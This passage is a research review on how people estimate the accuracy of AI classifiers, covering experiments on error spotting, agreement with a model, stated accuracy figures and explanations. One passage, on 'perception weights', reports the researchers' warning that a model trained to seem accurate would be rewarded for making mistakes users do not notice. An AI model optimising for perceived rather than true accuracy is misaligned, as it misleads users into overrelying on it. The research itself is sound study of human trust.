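Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, object that hedging leaves out what people notice. In their 2022 experiments, 45% of the faces shown were Black, but people's average estimate was above 50%. Hedging toward a prior guess below 50% can't push an estimate past 50%. They argue that rare things stand out and that people overcount them, but accept that hedging also plays a part. This is a good objection, and it applies to models too. People may remember a strong model's few mistakes, which would make them underrate the model. But the objection doesn't explain why workers overrated models that were 50% accurate, since those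 models' mistakes were as common as their correct predictions.

Noise in memory can have a similar effect. Costello and Watts (2012) argue in *Surprisingly Rational* that people reason correctly about probability but that random noise systematically biases their judgements. Suppose a viewer judges every prediction correctly, but later misremembers 10% of the right ones as wrong and 10% of the wrong ones as right. The error-spotting formula then applies with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The viewer would estimate a model's accuracy correctly if it were 50%, but would put a 75% accurate model at 70% and a perfect one at 90%.

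### Answers that run into the ends of the scale

The limit at 100% lowers the average estimate for a strong model even when people have no bias, but it cannot account for much of the compression. For the limit alone to produce an 11-point shortfall at the top, as for clothing, answers would have to scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Even then, the average would be less than 3 points too low for a 75% model and exactly right for a 50% model. The median is easy to check, because if the limit were the only cause, half of the answers for a perfect model would be cut to 100% and the median would be 100% however widely the answers scattered.

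In a subtler version of this explanation, people allow for the imprecision of their own impressions. Someone who has the impression that a model is perfect may reason that its true accuracy can only be the same or lower, and answer 95%. If impressions are equally imprecise all along the scale, the largest errors should come at 0% and 100%. Tong and colleagues tested this explanation on data from 86 people who judged proportions of dots, and it fitted worse than one in which impressions become more precise toward the ends of the scale. In the better-fitting explanation, the ends of the scale caused only a small part of the bias.

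The best clue to why people underrate the strongest models is that the errors in their estimates shrink near 100% when they judge dots, whose colour anyone can see, but remain large there when they judge predictions, both in the plots and for one of Papenmeier and colleagues' sets of perfect labels. The obvious difference is that a person can mistake a correct prediction for a wrong one. These false alarms are therefore the likeliest cause of the underrating, though the comparison is across different studies, and none was designed to test this explanation.

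### Experiments that would tell them apart

The existing averages can't show which cause is responsible, partly because the causes can combine. If a viewer first misses mistakes and raises false alarms at the illustrative rates, and then distorts the resulting proportion according to the illustrative curve, models at 50%, 75% and 100% would get estimates of about 58%, 68% and 82%. The workers' averages for animals were about 58%, 69% and 84%. But error spotting alone, with d = 0.69 and f = 0.16, fits just as closely, giving 58%, 71% and 84%, and three averages are too few to choose between the two explanations.

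The explanations do differ in what they predict for other experiments:

| Explanation | Average estimate for a perfect model | Effect of marking every mistake | Effect of showing more predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed mistakes and false alarms | 1 − f | Compression disappears | None, if d and f stay the same |
| Fixed distortion of proportions | 100% | None | None |
| Hedging toward a prior guess | Below 100% | Some compression remains | Compression shrinks |
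| Noise cut off at the ends | Below 100%, with a median of 100% | Errors remain near the ends | Errors shrink if answers scatter less |

The most useful experiment would show half of the participants which predictions are correct. They would see a plot with a green border around every correct prediction and a red one around every mistake, while the other half would see the same plot without borders. The first group would not have to spot errors themselves, so any compression remaining in their estimates would have another cause. The marked plot is much like a display of coloured dots, so the research on dots suggests that some compression would remain at 75% accuracy and very little at 100%.

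An easier method is to have people mark each prediction as right or wrong before they estimate the accuracy. The share they mark as right already reflects the mistakes they missed and the correct predictions they marked as wrong, so any gap between that share and their estimate has another cause. However, marking every prediction makes people look more carefully than they otherwise would.

An experiment could distinguish hedging from a fixed distortion by changing what people expect. One group could first judge several models that are about 60% accurate, and another group several that are about 90% accurate, with every mistake marked. Both groups would then judge the same 75% accurate model. They should give the same estimate if the distortion is fixed, but the group that saw the better models should give a higher one if people are hedging.

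## Judging predictions one by one without the answers

People often see a model's predictions one at a time, with nothing to show which are right. When an email program moves a message to the spam folder, for example, the user has only their own judgement to tell whether it is spam. In their 2022 experiment with jackets and laptops, Papenmeier and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by using three classifiers that made the same number of mistakes and differed only in which items they got wrong.

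### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

The researchers started from 3,560 descriptions of jackets and laptops, picked out 129 single sentences, and asked 54 crowd workers which product each sentence described. At least ten workers judged every sentence. The share who were right determined its difficulty:

- Every worker was right about the easy sentences. There were 35 of these, including "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" (a jacket).
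- About 70–80% of workers were right about the difficult ones. There were 11, including one about a product that is easy to clean and store (also a jacket).
- About 40–60% were right about the impossible ones, which is no better than guessing. There were 13.

This sorting was rough because so few workers judged each sentence. If a sentence splits people evenly, there is about a one in six chance that seven or eight workers out of ten will get it right, and it would then be classed as difficult rather than impossible. The real gap between the difficult and impossible sentences was therefore probably smaller than the percentages suggest. Sentence length did not differ noticeably among the three groups.

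The main set had ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible sentences. One classifier mislabelled eight of the easy sentences, another mislabelled eight of the difficult ones, and a third mislabelled eight of the impossible ones. Two more classifiers made no mistakes, one on the same set and one on a set of 30 easy sentences. The researchers invented all these labels because a real model would have spread its mistakes across all three kinds of sentence.

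The 225 participants, 45 for each classifier, saw one sentence at a time with its label and said whether the label was correct. They received no outcome feedback and didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels. At the end, they estimated how many of the 30 labels had been correct.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Agreement rate | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mistakes on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
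| Eight mistakes on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Eight mistakes on impossible sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| No mistakes, mixed sentences | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The three classifiers that made mistakes were equally accurate, but people's average estimates of their accuracy spanned 12 points, and all the differences between those averages were statistically significant. People's average estimate for the perfect classifier on mixed sentences was only four points higher than for a classifier that made eight mistakes.

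### What people accepted

The agreement rates for each kind of sentence show which mistakes people caught.

| Where the eight mistakes fell | Agreement on easy sentences | Agreement on difficult sentences | Agreement on impossible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 21% | 91% | 80% |
| Difficult sentences | 100% | 58% | 78% |
| Impossible sentences | 99% | 90% | 67% |

Eight of the ten labels were wrong, whether the mistakes were on easy, difficult or impossible sentences. A person who caught every mistake and accepted both correct labels would therefore agree with 20%. On easy sentences, people came very close to 20%. On difficult sentences, they agreed with 58%, or about six of the ten labels. If they accepted the two correct labels at the usual rate of about 90%, they must have accepted about four of the eight mistakes. The same calculation for impossible sentences gives about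 five of the eight.

Participants' comments help to explain this. Some wrote that they had said yes unless the label was clearly wrong. Others made up rules as they went along, and one decided that "quality" probably meant a jacket. Another couldn't tell whether "mac" meant a computer or a coat.

The labels swayed people when they were in doubt, as Papenmeier and colleagues conclude, but less than their comparison suggests. They compare the 67% agreement on impossible sentences with the 20% that perfect judgement would give, but nobody can recognise a mistake on a sentence that contains no clue. The crowd workers, who saw no labels, were right about half the time on these sentences, so participants who ignored the labels would have agreed with about 50% of them. The labels therefore raised agreement by about 17 points. On the difficult sentences, workers were right about three quarters of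 the time, so the expected agreement is 35%, and the labels raised it by about 23 points.

They also rejected some correct labels, about one in five on impossible sentences and one in ten on difficult ones. This is the main reason why their average estimate for the perfect classifier on mixed sentences was 18 points too low. They rejected 11% of its labels, which accounts for 11 of those points. The other seven arose between their yes and no answers and their final estimate.

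People's average estimate for the classifier with mistakes on difficult sentences was 73%, which was exactly right because their errors happened to cancel out. They missed about half of its mistakes, rejected about two correct labels on impossible sentences, and then gave a final estimate six points below the rate at which they had agreed with its labels.

### From the answers to the final estimate

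Participants underrated the classifier that made mistakes on easy sentences, and the agreement rates already explain why. They rejected about 11 of its 30 labels, including all eight mistakes and about three correct labels on harder sentences, and then estimated that about ten were wrong. The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily and so weigh more heavily in the final estimate, which psychologists call availability bias. If that were the cause, estimated accuracy should have been below the agreement rate, but this was the only classifier for which it wasn't.

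Another suggestion is that people may accept a label they are unsure of, remember the doubt, and allow for it in their final estimate. This would be reasonable, since someone who accepts ten labels while 70% sure of each should expect about three to be wrong. This explanation fits the results for the perfect classifier on mixed sentences, where the final estimates were well below the agreement rate. It fits the results for the classifier with mistakes on easy sentences less well. People accepted about 17 of that classifier's labels on difficult and impossible sentences and should have had many doubts, but their estimates were no lower than their agreement rate.

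The general tendency to distort proportions fits the results for all five classifiers better. With γ = 0.6 and δ = 1.2, the log-odds curve turns agreement rates of 64, 79, 86, 89 and 99% into estimates of 63, 73, 78, 81 and 95%. People's actual estimates averaged 66, 73, 78, 82 and 95%. Five averages are not enough to establish the curve, and it probably fits individuals less well. Most people who saw only easy sentences must have accepted all or nearly all of the labels. Since the curve leaves 100% unchanged, applying it to each person would give an average estimate of about 97%, not 95%.

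The attention checks may explain the rest. Two extra items looked like ordinary sentences but told participants to answer "no". A participant who remembered answering "no" twice might have counted two mistakes, which gives 28 out of 30, or 93%. The average estimate for the perfect classifier on easy sentences was equivalent to 1.5 mistakes, so the checks alone could account for it. Papenmeier and colleagues point this out, and add that everyone saw the same checks, so the comparisons between classifiers should still be valid. This is mostly fair, but the checks probably mattered most for this classifier, because its participants had hardly any other "no" answers to remember. Without the checks, the average might have been closer to 100%.

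### Weighting mistakes by how people see them

Papenmeier and colleagues propose giving each item a "perception weight", the amount by which a mistake on that item lowers perceived accuracy. Developers could then score a model by how accurate it will seem to its users.

The paper's results give a rough idea of how much people weighted each kind of mistake. On average, people estimated the perfect classifier's accuracy on the mixed set at 82%. Eight mistakes on easy sentences lowered this estimate by 16 points, or 2 points each. Mistakes on difficult sentences lowered it by about 1.1 points each, and those on impossible sentences by 0.5. Each mistake in a set of 30 actually lowers accuracy by 3.3 points, so people underestimated the effect of all three kinds.

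A measure that predicts perceived accuracy would need to weight each correct prediction that people are likely to reject, as well as the mistakes. If it weighted only the mistakes, a perfect classifier would score 100% on any set of items, but people estimated its accuracy at 82% on one set and 95% on the other.

The researchers warn that training a model to score well on such a measure could manipulate users into overestimating it and relying on it too much. If a model made two fewer mistakes on easy sentences and six more on impossible ones, its true accuracy would fall by 13 points, but its perceived accuracy, estimated with the rough weights, would rise by about one. The weights are useful for predicting what users will believe, but training a model on them would reward it for making mistakes that users don't notice.

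The researchers suggest repeating the experiment without the yes-or-no questions and with other material, such as spam. A model can miss a spam message about "biitcoiin" that any person would recognise.

### Using agreement in place of the truth

A person with a firm opinion about a case can check a prediction only by comparing it with that opinion. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people judge a whole model this way. Participants read 22 facts about a speed date and predicted whether one of the two people wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer.

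The first experiment had 301 participants. For the first 20 dates, the researchers chose cases where at least 80% of people in a pilot study had given the same answer, and where people tended to be confident. The majority answer was right in 14 of these cases and wrong in six. Three models were also right in 14 of the 20, an accuracy of 70%, but they differed in how often they agreed with the majority:

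- One model gave the majority answer in all 20 cases, so it made the same six mistakes as most people.
- Another gave the majority answer in 14 cases.
- The last gave it in only eight. It was right in all six cases that most people got wrong, and wrong in six that most people got right.

Participants never learned whether any prediction was correct. After the 20 cases, they guessed the model's accuracy. Those whose model had agreed with them more gave higher guesses, although the models were equally accurate. They also considered the model more competent and reliable. In the next ten cases, all three models made identical predictions. People whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than people whose model had agreed with them least, and the trend was the same whether the model was right or wrong.

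A little arithmetic shows how far agreement can mislead. Suppose a person is right in a share h of cases, a model is right in a share a, and both are wrong in a share s. If there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Both are right in a + h − 1 + s of the cases, so the agreement rate is

a + h − 1 + 2s.

This is what the error-spotting formula gives for a viewer who rejects every prediction that differs from their own answer. For a person and a model that are each right 80% of the time, it gives:

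| How their mistakes overlap | Both wrong | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0% | 60% |
| Only by chance | 4% | 68% |
| On half of the person's mistakes | 10% | 80% |
| Always on the same case | 20% | 100% |

The model's accuracy is 80% in every row. A person who uses agreement as an estimate of accuracy would put it at 60% in the first row and 100% in the last. Whatever the model's accuracy, agreement is higher whenever the model is wrong in more than half of the cases that the person gets wrong.

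If the person's and the model's mistakes coincide only by chance, the correction for missed mistakes and false alarms works here too. In the second row, the person notices 80% of the model's mistakes and rejects 20% of its correct predictions, so the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is (0.68 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 80%. But the person has to know their own accuracy, which is hard without the answers.

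In practice, people and models are probably wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance. A blurred photograph is hard for both people and models, and a model that learns from labels made by people can learn their mistakes too. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them. In their experiment, the model that agreed with people least often was right in every case where most people needed help, but people gave it the lowest accuracy estimates.

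People take some account of their own confidence when they estimate a model's accuracy. In another experiment, with 402 people, Lu and Yin used four models that were all 83% accurate and varied whether the models' agreements and disagreements with participants fell on cases where people tend to be confident. Participants tended to give a model a higher estimate when it agreed with them on cases they were confident about, and a lower one when it disagreed on those cases. This is sensible, because disagreement is only weak evidence against a model if the person was guessing. The finding is less secure than the first one, because the groups experienced slightly different amounts of agreement, and the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

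In an experiment with 466 people, once participants learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect on how much they relied on it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied the written reasoning of language models and found that agreement with the model's answer had the strongest influence on trust even when the reasoning was flawed.

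### Do obvious mistakes count for more when people know about all of them?

In the laptop and jacket experiment, mistakes on easy sentences lowered people's opinion of the model more, mainly because people noticed them. People might also judge a model more harshly for failing at something easy. To separate these explanations, researchers have to make sure people know about every mistake.

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) ran experiments with 901 people. They first measured how often people were right when they judged someone's age from a photograph, predicted whether a defendant would re-offend, or predicted the outcome of a speed date. They then built equally accurate decision aids. Some made mistakes only on the cases people found hardest, and others only on the cases people found easiest. For the first 25 cases, participants learned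 after each one whether the aid had been right. Despite this feedback, they perceived the aids that made mistakes on the hardest cases as more accurate.

People therefore seem to hold strange mistakes against a model even when they also know about the ordinary ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants gave their opinions after those 25 cases and another 25 without feedback, where they may have missed mistakes.

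A more recent experiment found little sign of this in people's behavior. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, which were either the simplest or the most complex. After seeing every result and a summary, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, but the difference was not significant.

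The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to do more harm than failures on complex ones, partly because of Papenmeier and colleagues' result. The bidding experiment doesn't overturn that result, because bids measure reliance rather than perceived accuracy and everyone knew how many failures there had been. Two extra failures lowered bids by only two or three cents, and the comparison between simple and complex diagrams is too uncertain to rule out an effect of that size. Failures on simple diagrams did slightly lower people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them.

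People may excuse a model for mistakes on images of things it never learned to recognize. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, tested this with 130 people who monitored a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. The model got five of every 15 pictures wrong. Half of the participants saw it make mistakes on cats and dogs, and the others saw it make mistakes on animals it had no category for, such as squirrels. A yellow border marked every mistake as a low-confidence prediction.

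Ratings of the model's performance averaged 3.4 out of 5 when the mistakes were on unfamiliar animals and 3.1 when they were on cats and dogs. The difference was not significant, and people's willingness to rely on the model didn't clearly differ either. But people found it clearer how the model worked when it failed on unfamiliar animals. One participant explained that nobody had programmed it to recognise anything else, while participants in the other group had to guess at causes such as lighting or breed. Harris and colleagues planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a small difference in the performance ratings. They also didn't ask people to estimate the model's accuracy as a percentage. The study does show that people can understand a model's mistakes better without thinking much more highly of its performance.

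### False alarms and misses

A model that detects something, such as spam or a tumour, can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. Accuracy counts both errors equally. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested whether people do too. They built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and let the user add the meeting to a calendar with a click. Participants used it to deal with 20 emails. One version made eight false alarms and two misses, and the other made two false alarms and eight misses. Both versions were right about ten emails, so their accuracy was 50%.

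The 325 participants in the analysis preferred the version with many false alarms to the one with many misses. On average, they estimated the first to be 71% accurate and the second 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected people to prefer fewer false alarms, as many designers assume. They explain the result by the effort each mistake causes. A user can ignore a wrongly highlighted sentence, but has to spot a missed request and enter the meeting by hand.

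Another explanation is the wording of the question. Participants rated how well the assistant worked on a scale from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting". Many may have taken this to mean recall, the share of real requests that the assistant caught. The version with many false alarms caught five of seven requests, or 71%, which was also its average rating. The other version caught five of 13, or 38%. This doesn't match its average rating, but it is consistent with people rating that version lower. Someone who ignored the emails without requests would have been answering the question as written, so this would not have been an error.

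Participants with the second version also had more meetings to arrange, 13 instead of seven, and the assistant helped with only five of them. The 13-point gap therefore can't be attributed to the type of mistake alone.

Participants rated both versions of the assistant above 50%, even though about half of them had seen a display beforehand that could state this figure. Before using the assistant, people had expected it to work about 75% of the time, which may have kept their ratings higher. Kocielnik and colleagues do not claim that false alarms are always less harmful than misses. Users of a film recommender, for example, will notice a bad suggestion but will never know about a good film it failed to suggest.

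### Correct predictions with senseless explanations

Some models highlight the part of an image their prediction depends on. Users may doubt an obviously correct prediction if the highlighted part makes no sense to them. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, with 60 students and a simulated system that labelled pictures as cats or dogs.

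Each student reviewed 40 labelled pictures, with either 95% or 70% of the labels correct. One group saw only the pictures and labels. Another also saw red boxes around features that people use to recognise the animal, such as its eyes, ears and paws. The last group saw boxes around background or plain patches of fur instead. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand and had 14 people check that the boxes around recognisable features looked sensible and the others didn't.

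The students then predicted, for each of 50 new pictures, whether the system would label it correctly. The share of "yes" answers indirectly measured how accurate they thought the system was. Finally, they estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage.

Compared with no explanation, senseless explanations lowered perceived accuracy on both measures, whether the system was 95% or 70% accurate. Sensible explanations did not raise it. Without explanations, the estimates were fairly close to the truth. Across all groups, students overrated the less accurate system relative to the more accurate one, which is consistent with estimates being pulled toward the middle. Each combination of accuracy and explanation had only about ten students, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

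Missed mistakes and false alarms can hardly explain the result, because anyone can tell a cat from a dog. The students could see that most of the labels were right, but still expected the system to do worse. Nourani and colleagues call this underestimation, but it may have been good reasoning. A system that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could easily fail on a dog indoors, so its accuracy on 40 pictures is a weaker guide to its accuracy on the next 50. The final question was about the system's accuracy in general. To show that senseless explanations distort people's view of what they have seen, the researchers would have had to ask what share of the 40 labels were correct.

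*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) suggests that faulty explanations also affect decisions. It tested models that first detect features people can name and then base their prediction on them. In an exploratory analysis of cases where the prediction was correct, participants seemed more likely to reject it if some of the detected features were wrong. Each case had at most two wrong features. When participants could correct the features themselves, the errors had almost no effect on their decisions.

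## Reading a stated accuracy figure

People often see a model's accuracy figure before any of its predictions. To use a figure such as "90% accurate", they have to decide whether to believe it and whether it holds for their own cases, since the developer measured it on other data. Then they have to compare it with how often they would be right without help.

On a yes-or-no question, a person who is right 60% of the time and can't tell which predictions are wrong should always follow a model that is right 80% of the time. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% should change this person's beliefs but not their decisions. Most experiments on stated accuracy measure decisions, so they give only indirect evidence about what people believe.

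### Low figures have little effect

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) used the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later adopted. In this task, people make a prediction, see the model's, and then give a final answer. In the first experiment, 1,994 people did this for 40 dates. One group got no accuracy figure. The others read that the model had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw a reminder of that figure with every prediction.

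Everyone saw the same predictions, so the groups differed only in the accuracy figure they were given. Each figure was true, because the researchers had built four models that had these accuracies on 500 other cases and gave the same answers for the 40 dates.

The main measure of reliance was how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. During the first 20 dates, people switched more often when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Those who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who saw no figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that, without a high figure, people switched about 30% of the time and their final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time. With a high figure, about 80% of final answers matched. If these figures are right, people already agreed with the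 model on about 64% of the dates before seeing its answer, and a high figure raised switching from 30% to roughly 44%.

The stated accuracy figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no clear difference.

People may compare the stated figure with their own ability, which would explain the gap between 70% and 90%. Someone who expects to be right 75% of the time has good reason to follow a model that is 90% or 95% accurate, but no reason to follow one that is 60% or 70% accurate. This would also explain why leaving out the figure had much the same effect as stating a low one. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not ask people to estimate their own accuracy.

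### When results contradict the figure

After 20 dates, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. The stated figure still affected switching over the next 20 dates, but it now accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

Yin and colleagues then varied the observed accuracy in two more experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people.

| Stated accuracies compared | Observed accuracy on the first 20 dates | Did the stated figure still affect switching afterwards? |
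|---|---|---|
| None, 60%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 60% and 90% | 55% | No clear effect |
| 60% and 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 50% and 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at every level |

The last row suggests that a stated figure can still matter after bad results, since a wider gap between the stated figures had an effect even when the model had been right only 55% of the time. The researchers suspect that the second row shows no effect because the difference between stating 60% and stating 90% had too small an effect to detect with that number of people.

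In the last experiment, the model's predictions for the second 20 dates were the same in every group. People switched more often if the model had done well on the first 20, whatever its stated accuracy.

If the 20 dates are the same kind of case as the 500 used for testing, someone who read 90% should barely change their estimate after seeing the model get 16 of 20 right (80%). A model that got 450 of 500 right and then 16 of 20 has been right 466 times out of 520, which is 89.6%. But the new cases may be different, and then the 20 results are the more relevant evidence. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20. Anyone who saw that result after reading 90% had good grounds to conclude that the figure did not apply to these dates.

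The same reasoning applies to good results. A model that is right 60% of the time would get 20 out of 20 about once in 27,000 tries, so people who saw a perfect score should have been just as ready to disregard a stated 60%. They still switched less often than people who had read 90%. People who read a low figure may therefore continue to rely less on a model that does well.

These participants had only limited "experience" with the model, because they learned how many of its predictions were right but not which ones. In effect, they received a second stated accuracy figure, based on fewer but more relevant cases. People who see whether each prediction is right may weigh the evidence differently.

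### Learning one's own score

In the first experiment, all ten groups (five accuracy conditions, each with and without a bonus) agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen. This included people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then learned that its accuracy was only 80%. If they had only compared the two figures, they should have relied on the model less.

The screen also showed participants their own accuracy, and only 68 of the 1,994 (3.4%) had matched the model's. Yin and colleagues therefore looked at the 176 people in the groups with a stated 60% or 70% whose own score was above the stated figure but below 80%. If these people compared themselves with the stated figure, they should have relied on the model less after the feedback. Instead, their average switch rate rose by 11 to 23 points, depending on the group, although the rise was statistically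 significant only in the two larger groups.

People therefore seem to compare the model's results with their own. This analysis was exploratory, and no group continued without seeing the screen, so some of the rise in reliance may have come from tiredness or familiarity with the task. Those can't explain all of it, because people who had read 90% and then saw 55% did not clearly rely on the model more, even if they had scored below 55% themselves.

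The researchers suggest having people try a task without help before they use a model for it. This is good advice if people also get their scores. Otherwise they may overestimate their own ability.

### What the figure does to belief

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, came closer to measuring perceived accuracy. Their 1,224 participants did the same dating task and, after each prediction, estimated the chance, from 0 to 1, that the model was right. The average of these answers is an estimate of how often the model was right.

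The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Each prediction also came with a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the chance that that prediction is correct. Half of the participants saw only scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and the other half saw only scores between 0.8 and 1. After 20 dates, all participants found out that the model had been right 55% or 95% of the time.

Before that feedback, in the groups whose model was right 55% of the time, people who read a stated accuracy of 90% gave estimates only 2.7 points higher on average than people who read 60%. The difference would have been 30 points if everyone had taken the figures at face value. High confidence scores raised the estimates by 7.2 points.

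Participants had read about each date and formed their own opinion before they judged the prediction, so the stated accuracy figure was only part of their evidence. The confidence score was also on the screen, on the same scale as their answer, and Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people used it as a starting point and adjusted from there. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore nine tenths of any accuracy figure.

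The stated accuracy and the confidence scores could also contradict each other. If a model's scores are well calibrated, their average matches its accuracy, so a model whose scores never exceed 0.8 can't be 90% accurate. Some participants saw that combination, and others saw a model with a stated accuracy of 60% whose scores never fell below 0.8. These participants had reason to doubt one of the numbers, and a stated accuracy would probably have had more effect without the scores.

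Confidence scores clearly affected what people believed but had no reliable effect on how often they switched. The stated accuracy figure affected both slightly. In the same groups, reading 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 5.5 points before the feedback.

After the feedback, the observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which makes different measures comparable.

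| Change | Effect on belief that the prediction is right | Effect on switching |
|---|---|---|
| High instead of low confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% instead of 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The observed accuracies were 40 points apart and the stated ones 30, so their effects should be compared per percentage point. On that basis, observed accuracy had about three times as much effect as stated accuracy on whether people switched, but only about a quarter more effect on their estimates of the model's accuracy. An experimenter who looked only at switching would wrongly conclude that people had almost stopped believing the stated figure.

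Rechkemmer and Yin offer a plausible reason for the difference. People may switch to a prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold. If so, a rise from 55% to 62% could fail to change any decisions.

### Stated accuracy as a gamble

Researchers can also measure how much weight people give a percentage in their decisions by having them choose between gambles. Suppose someone is equally happy with a 90% chance of $100 and $71 for sure. If they value money in proportion to its amount, they give the 90% chance a weight of 71%. Repeating this for many probabilities gives a weighting function, which converts stated probabilities into weights.

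Tversky and Kahneman fitted a well-known version in 1992 to choices about ordinary gambles:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

For gains, the typical value of γ was 0.61. With that value, a stated 90% gets a weight of 71%, and a stated 30% gets a weight of 32%. Like the log-odds curve for judging proportions, this curve gives large probabilities too little weight and small ones too much.

Researchers could measure how much weight people give a stated accuracy in the same way, by offering them a choice between a guaranteed sum and a prize they win only if a model's prediction is right.

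The weight inferred from such choices may differ from what a person believes. Someone may be quite sure that a model is right 90% of the time and still prefer a certain $75 to betting on it, because losing would be unpleasant. If asked how many of the next 100 predictions will be right, the same person may well answer 90. The choices also depend on how much each extra dollar matters to the person, and researchers have to separate this from the weight given to the probability.

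Estimating an average curve also takes a fair number of people. If 20 people's weights for a stated 90% had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to detect a large distortion, but not to compare groups such as younger and older users. Asking each person more questions would improve the individual curves, but it would not make the 20 people more typical of the public.

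If people act as though a stated accuracy of 90% were 80%, they may doubt the figure, or they may believe it but give it less weight because they dislike the risk. The difference matters to a designer who considers stating 90% for a model that is right 80% of the time. People would make suitable choices in either case, but those who believed the figure would be misled about the model's accuracy. An experiment that varied the stated accuracy and asked the same people for both a choice and an estimate would show which explanation is correct.

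### Right 80% of the time, or wrong 20%

A model that is right 80% of the time is wrong 20% of the time, but people can respond differently to the two descriptions. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants in a medical task what percentage of the AI's recommendations were mistaken, describing it either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. People who read about the risk of error followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias.

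They may have thought the AI was less accurate, or they may have believed the same number and checked the suggestions more carefully. In the second case, the wording would have improved their decisions without changing how accurate they thought the AI was. Asking them to estimate its accuracy as a percentage would distinguish the two. A warning that makes people reject all suggestions more often would help only with a poor model, so it also matters whether they reject more of the correct ones.

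The choice between stating accuracy and stating the error rate probably matters most for very accurate models. A drop from 98% to 96% accuracy sounds slight, but it doubles the number of mistakes. The error rate would be more useful to someone who has to find and fix those mistakes.

### Comparing accuracy with trains and vaccines

Perhaps people make little use of a percentage because they don't have an intuitive sense of what it means. He et al. tested whether a familiar comparison would help. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the figure and an analogy comparing the system's accuracy to that of the five-day weather forecast, the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, or the punctuality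 of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies clearly changed how much people relied on the system. People's final answers were right 54% of the time with advice alone, 55% with the figure, and 48% with an analogy. The drop in the analogy group was statistically significant but amounted to less than one loan in ten.

The plain figure's lack of effect is consistent with the dating experiments, where figures of 60% and 70% also had little effect. He and colleagues chose 75% because following a 95% accurate system would have been too obvious a choice. Their result is therefore weak evidence about higher figures.

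These people would have done better by following the advice. The system was right about seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice averaged 43%. Yet in the main study, people switched to the system's answer in only about 40% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it.

They were also poor at choosing when to switch. About half of their mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and half from rejecting correct advice. Since they made almost five mistakes each, their final answers must have matched wrong advice almost 80% of the time and correct advice only about 65% of the time. People's own answers on these loans were wrong more often than right, so they tended to match the system's mistakes.

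He et al. think that people overestimated their own skill, and that the analogies made matters worse by reminding them that the system could fail. Both ideas are reasonable, but the study measured neither, since participants did not estimate their own accuracy or the system's. The second idea also fits the results poorly. The paper describes reduced reliance in the analogy group, but its measures of reliance did not differ significantly between groups.

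Some participants' comments suggest that the effect of an analogy depends on what people already believe about the thing used for comparison. One participant thought weather forecasts were usually wrong and found it ironic to see them called 75% accurate. Another had never taken a French train. Of the 57 people who commented unfavourably, 14 said the percentage was clear enough by itself.

Familiar analogies made people feel that they understood the system better. But feeling informed was not associated with better decisions, and the analogies did not help people who were less comfortable with numbers any more than they helped others.

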